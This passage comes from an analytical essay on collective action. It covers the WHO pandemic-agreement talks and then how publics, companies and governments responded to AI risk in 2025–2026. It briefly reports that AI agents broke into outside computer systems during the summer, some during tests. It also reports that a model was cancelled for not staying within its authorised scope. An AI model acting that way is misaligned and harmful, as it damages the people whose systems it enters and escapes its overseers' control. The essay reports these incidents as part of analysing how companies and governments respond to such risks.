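
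He was largely right about politicisation, at least in the United States. Jacob Wallace and colleagues compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida. Once all adults could get vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats, though there had been no clear gap before. In 2025 the American health department, led by the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had designed within days. President Donald Trump, who appointed Kennedy, had launched the programme that paid for much of the early vaccine development. In Britain the main parties all supported vaccination, so politicisation is a serious risk but not a certainty.

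### What governments did with the lessons

On 20 May 2025 the members of the WHO adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to be legally binding. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs and what they will get in return. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*.

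Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. The dispute is a direct result of how countries shared vaccines during Covid. Poorer countries don't want to hand over pathogen samples and then wait for donated vaccines again. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says developed countries want companies to be able to use the genetic sequences anonymously. Nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it developed from a sequence, because nobody would know the company had used it.

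The African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), a manufacturer would get access only after signing a contract with the WHO to share the benefits. Pakistan's delegate told the meeting that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". Rich countries reasonably worry that scientists who must negotiate contracts before they see a sequence could lose the kind of days that mattered so much in January 2020.

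An earlier, similar dispute ended well. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it could not afford the vaccines that companies might make from them. Four years later WHO members agreed that companies using the WHO's network for pandemic flu samples would contribute money and promise the WHO some of their products. The deal was easier to reach because it covered only influenza.

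Few of the current negotiators seem to feel much urgency. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported after the September 2026 round that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The latest round ended on 13 November, and participants said they had made significant progress. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, they plan three more sessions early in 2027 and still hope to finish by May, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

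The United States will not be part of it. It left the WHO on 22 January 2026, after 78 years of membership. WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* quotes the American health department, which blamed the organisation for declaring an emergency too late and for praising China despite evidence that it had suppressed information. The WHO was slow and too polite to China in January 2020. But leaving gives the United States less influence over how the organisation handles the next outbreak, and less of a right to see what other members report. The government says it will rely on agreements with individual countries, and it signed dozens of them in December 2025.

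The US withdrawal also removed about a fifth of the WHO's funding. 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, reports that the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of its staff within six months. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. Argentina has also left the WHO.

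In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 3 for a nonbinding declaration calling for more cooperation against pandemics, with the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed. Some practical improvements have survived. Amended international health rules took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level of alert for pandemics, though the United States rejected them. The WHO also aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours.

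Governments have drawn lessons from Covid that are hard to reconcile. Poorer countries now ask for guarantees before they share anything, but the American government has come to distrust the organisation that would enforce those guarantees. Even if negotiators finish the annex in May, 60 countries will have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

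## How companies, governments and the public have responded to AI

The premise is true only if societies handle AI well, so their response to AI is the most direct test available. The test is still early, since ChatGPT turned four in November 2026. By comparison, the United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs four years after chemists warned about them, but the treaty that cut CFCs worldwide came nine years after the ban.

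### What each view predicts

If societies can respond to a slow danger when they get help, concern should grow with the evidence and spread across party lines. Governments should then turn that concern into binding rules for companies, with someone checking compliance. Rival countries should eventually agree on some rules too.

Psychological pessimists would expect people to ignore AI until it hurts them, to panic, or to care only about nearby harms such as losing their jobs. Structural pessimists would expect nobody to slow down even if the public, executives and officials all sincerely wanted to. They would expect many warnings and voluntary promises, but would also expect companies to drop any promise that becomes expensive.

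A worried public is therefore evidence against psychological pessimism but not against structural pessimism. Evidence against structural pessimism would be someone giving up an advantage that a rival could take. Weak agreements are little evidence either way. The 1985 Vienna convention on ozone required very little but led to real cuts two years later, while the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than fifty years.

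### Slower, but ahead of China

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Among Democrats 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the parties largely agreed on that.

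In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

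The public seems cautious rather than panicked. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, although AI agents had broken into the systems of private companies and government agencies in between. People were cautious well before that. In a May 2025 poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, though this was easy to agree with because the alternative was to rush and risk mistakes. Campaigners who expect a warning shot to transform public opinion have some reason for doubt, since the answer to Quinnipiac's question about harm changed so little after the summer's incidents.

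Most Americans also want the United States to compete with China on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a mid-September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults in which few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China on AI. Since 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least 46% must have held both views.

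Wanting both is coherent if China slows down too. These voters resemble players in a stag hunt, who would hold back if they trusted the other side to do the same. But they disagree about international coordination, the obvious way to arrange this. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. Restraint at home has support in both parties, but a treaty could easily become a partisan issue.

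The large majorities may overstate public support. None of these questions asked people to give up money, and in the climate surveys described earlier, far more people promised a donation than made one. "Safety" also means different things to different people. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This suggests that some of the support for safety standards is support for rules against fraud or hacking, and might not extend to a limit on superintelligence.

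Evidence that people know little about AI is weaker than it may seem. A Pew survey of more than 3,400 adults, covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, found that 46% didn't know whether AI had ever played a part in their medical care, but their doctors may not have told them.

Younger people are the most worried. Pointer reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) that 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those over 60. Bostrom argued that old people have more reason than young people to want superintelligence soon, which fits this gap. But young people's fear of losing a job before their careers have properly started is probably a better explanation than older people's hopes of a cure for ageing.

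Many of these people don't know whom to ask for help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 74% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Voting against data centres

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter AI guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But in the election itself, AI mattered to voters mostly because of data centres.

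Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a moratorium on building data centres. Her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development" but later turned against new permits. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats critical of data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia.

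Local ballots were even more one-sided. Voters in ten states considered 41 measures to restrict data centres, and by one count they sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Some of the measures were only advisory.

Under Olson's theory of collective action, the AI companies should have had the advantage, since they were few, rich and well organised. Yet the political groups they funded struggled to turn their spending into victories, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Opponents probably found it easier to organise because data centres are built in specific towns and affect local people's electricity bills. Lobbying was easier for the industry when AI was an abstract subject in Washington.

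Psychological pessimists can fairly point out that voters acted on concerns about noise, energy use and jobs, and that few were trying to prevent human extinction. Opposition was already strong in May, when *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans didn't want an AI data centre nearby. A law passed for the wrong reason can still slow AI down, but a moratorium on construction would be a clumsy way to do it. It would restrict a hospital's computing as much as a frontier training run, have no effect in China, and leave developers free to move to the next state.

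It might not slow frontier AI by much either. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American data centre capacity due to open by 2030. If the new governor stopped all of it and none moved elsewhere, better algorithms would make up for the loss in a little over three months, according to the estimate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites. A banker quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) expects capacity already under construction to keep AI models improving through 2028. But investors were worried, and two days after the election shares in Nvidia fell 9.3% and shares in its rival AMD fell 17.3%.

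### What companies promised and what they paused

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without that promise. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic, the company most associated with safety, made a promise when it required little sacrifice and withdrew it as the race tightened. This is a very strong example for structural pessimists. In Anthropic's defence, a pause by only one of several close rivals might achieve little, and an honest conditional promise is worth more than an unconditional one that the company would break. Conditional cooperation also worked well in the laboratory games, but those players could see what the others did or had a vote that bound everyone. If every leading company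 will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, and they are all within a few months of each other, none will pause, even if all would prefer a joint pause to the race.

Employees have also tried to influence AI companies from inside, as in July 2026, when staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They have more influence than most workers because skilled AI researchers are scarce. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. But they were defending their boss and the value of their shares. Nobody has shown that as many would risk their jobs to slow their own company down, and signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

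Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, some during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause on work with its most capable models. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Pointer notes.

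Most of these responses were reactions to incidents. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. Stopping then doesn't show that it would be willing to develop AI more slowly, just as grounding a type of aircraft after a crash doesn't show that airlines would be willing to fly less.

OpenAI's cancelled release is better evidence of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI therefore held it back before the public had used it, while competitors were free to sell their products. But a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell to businesses, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release.

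The early pauses also required little sacrifice. By the estimate Carlsmith cites, two weeks of algorithmic progress would let a rival reach a given level of performance with about 4% less computing power. Cancelling a flagship model probably sacrifices far more, perhaps months of sales, but OpenAI has published no figure. OpenAI also postponed its plan to sell shares to the public in 2026, but Pointer gives no reason for the delay, so it shouldn't count as a sacrifice for safety.

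Two leading companies paused within weeks of each other, which structural pessimists might not have expected. But both had incidents to deal with, so neither lost ground to a rival that had no incident of its own. A harder test would be if one company found a serious danger in its own system and the others had found none in theirs.

Outsiders mostly had to rely on the companies' own statements about what had stopped and when it started again. The outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September could provide better information if they get enough access and are allowed to publish their findings.

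Executives continue to warn about AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". VOA reports that he called on researchers to depart from the "default path". Meta is still building frontier AI, so his essay is at least as consistent with structural pessimism as with trust in collective action.

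### Binding laws and a voluntary accord

Governments have passed binding laws on AI, contrary to the most pessimistic structural account of collective action. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

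California's law matters more than most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow plans for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. States have also made rules about more everyday harms. Illinois, for instance, banned AI therapy in August 2025.

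California's law is the weaker successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The law's largest fine for a violation is $1 million, and the European maximum is at least 15 times as high. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue of $500 million. The leading developers earn many times more, so the fine would barely affect them.

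None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may be. They mostly require companies to identify dangers and disclose them, which helps a society notice and reason about those dangers but does not stop the race to build more capable AI. In July 2026 the European Union also delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. Affected companies had asked for more time, and European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China.

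The US federal government has resisted binding rules. In 2025 some members of Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls and bring in outside auditors, but no law enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". This falls short of what the public wanted. In polls taken that month, 86% wanted the government to require independent standards. The accord could still be useful if auditors publish unfavorable findings, but they will probably do so rarely if the companies choose and pay them.

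Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some of them want strict limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June to halt new data centres, which went to committees and has not become law. Any such law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

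Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, which the government uses largely to control political content. The rules contain little about loss of control over AI, but they suggest that the Chinese government could enforce a limit on its own companies if it wanted to.

### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognised that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to cooperate on research and keep meeting. Governments gave this warning early, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but the declaration did not require anyone to do anything differently.

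The international summits on AI gradually moved away from safety. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, but by February 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Downs's issue-attention cycle describes this fairly well, except that governments' attention shifted because they had become more interested in the money to be made from AI, not because the danger had turned out to be expensive to fix.

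American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement, and the talks did not become regular. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the two countries tried again. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Stan pointed out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

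On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods may be the most valuable part, because officials who trust the same tests are less likely to disagree about whether the danger is real. It also reveals less than an inspection would.

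The incident channel is more like the telegraph link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The link helped prevent misunderstandings but did not limit weapons, and the superpowers took another nine years to agree on limits for long-range missiles. An AI channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other, but it would not stop either from building such a system.

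Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed on human control of military decisions involving AI, but his words leave the scope of the agreement unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second rule is much narrower and would allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once an officer had ordered the attack.

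VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Even a written version would be very hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer thought about a decision or just approved what the computer recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. That goal would give the army a strong reason to make the human's part in each decision as short as possible.

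The American and Chinese governments both want to manage AI accidents without slowing down. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The day after the meeting, Trump spoke of joint safeguards and also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

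Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly offered to slow down if the other did. Chips may also be losing some of their value as a reward for cooperation. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips the United States lets them buy because they are trying to develop their own, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariffs were among the main unresolved issues.

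The table gives a rough judgement of how each response fits the predictions.

| Response | Does it bind? | Who checks it? | Prediction it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large majorities of Americans want AI to slow down | No | Not applicable | The premise, on noticing and reasoning |
| Local votes against data centres (2026) | Mostly | Local officials can see construction | Partly psychological pessimism, since local harms mattered most |
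| Anthropic drops its unconditional pause pledge (February 2026) | No | Not applicable | Structural pessimism |
| Employees' open letter (July 2026) | No | Not applicable | The premise on caring, though the letter has no force |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic (summer 2026) | No | Mostly the companies themselves | The premise, weakly, since incidents forced the issue |
| OpenAI cancels a release (September 2026) | No | Mostly OpenAI itself | The premise, more strongly |
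| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | The premise, with help |
| California and New York laws | Yes, with small fines | State officials, relying largely on company reports | The premise, with help, but without limits on capability |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Outside auditors, if companies keep their promise | Structural pessimism |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | Nobody | The premise on noticing, structural pessimism on acting |
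| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | Nobody | Either, depending on what follows |
| Understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | No, and unwritten | Nobody | Structural pessimism, unless a written rule follows |
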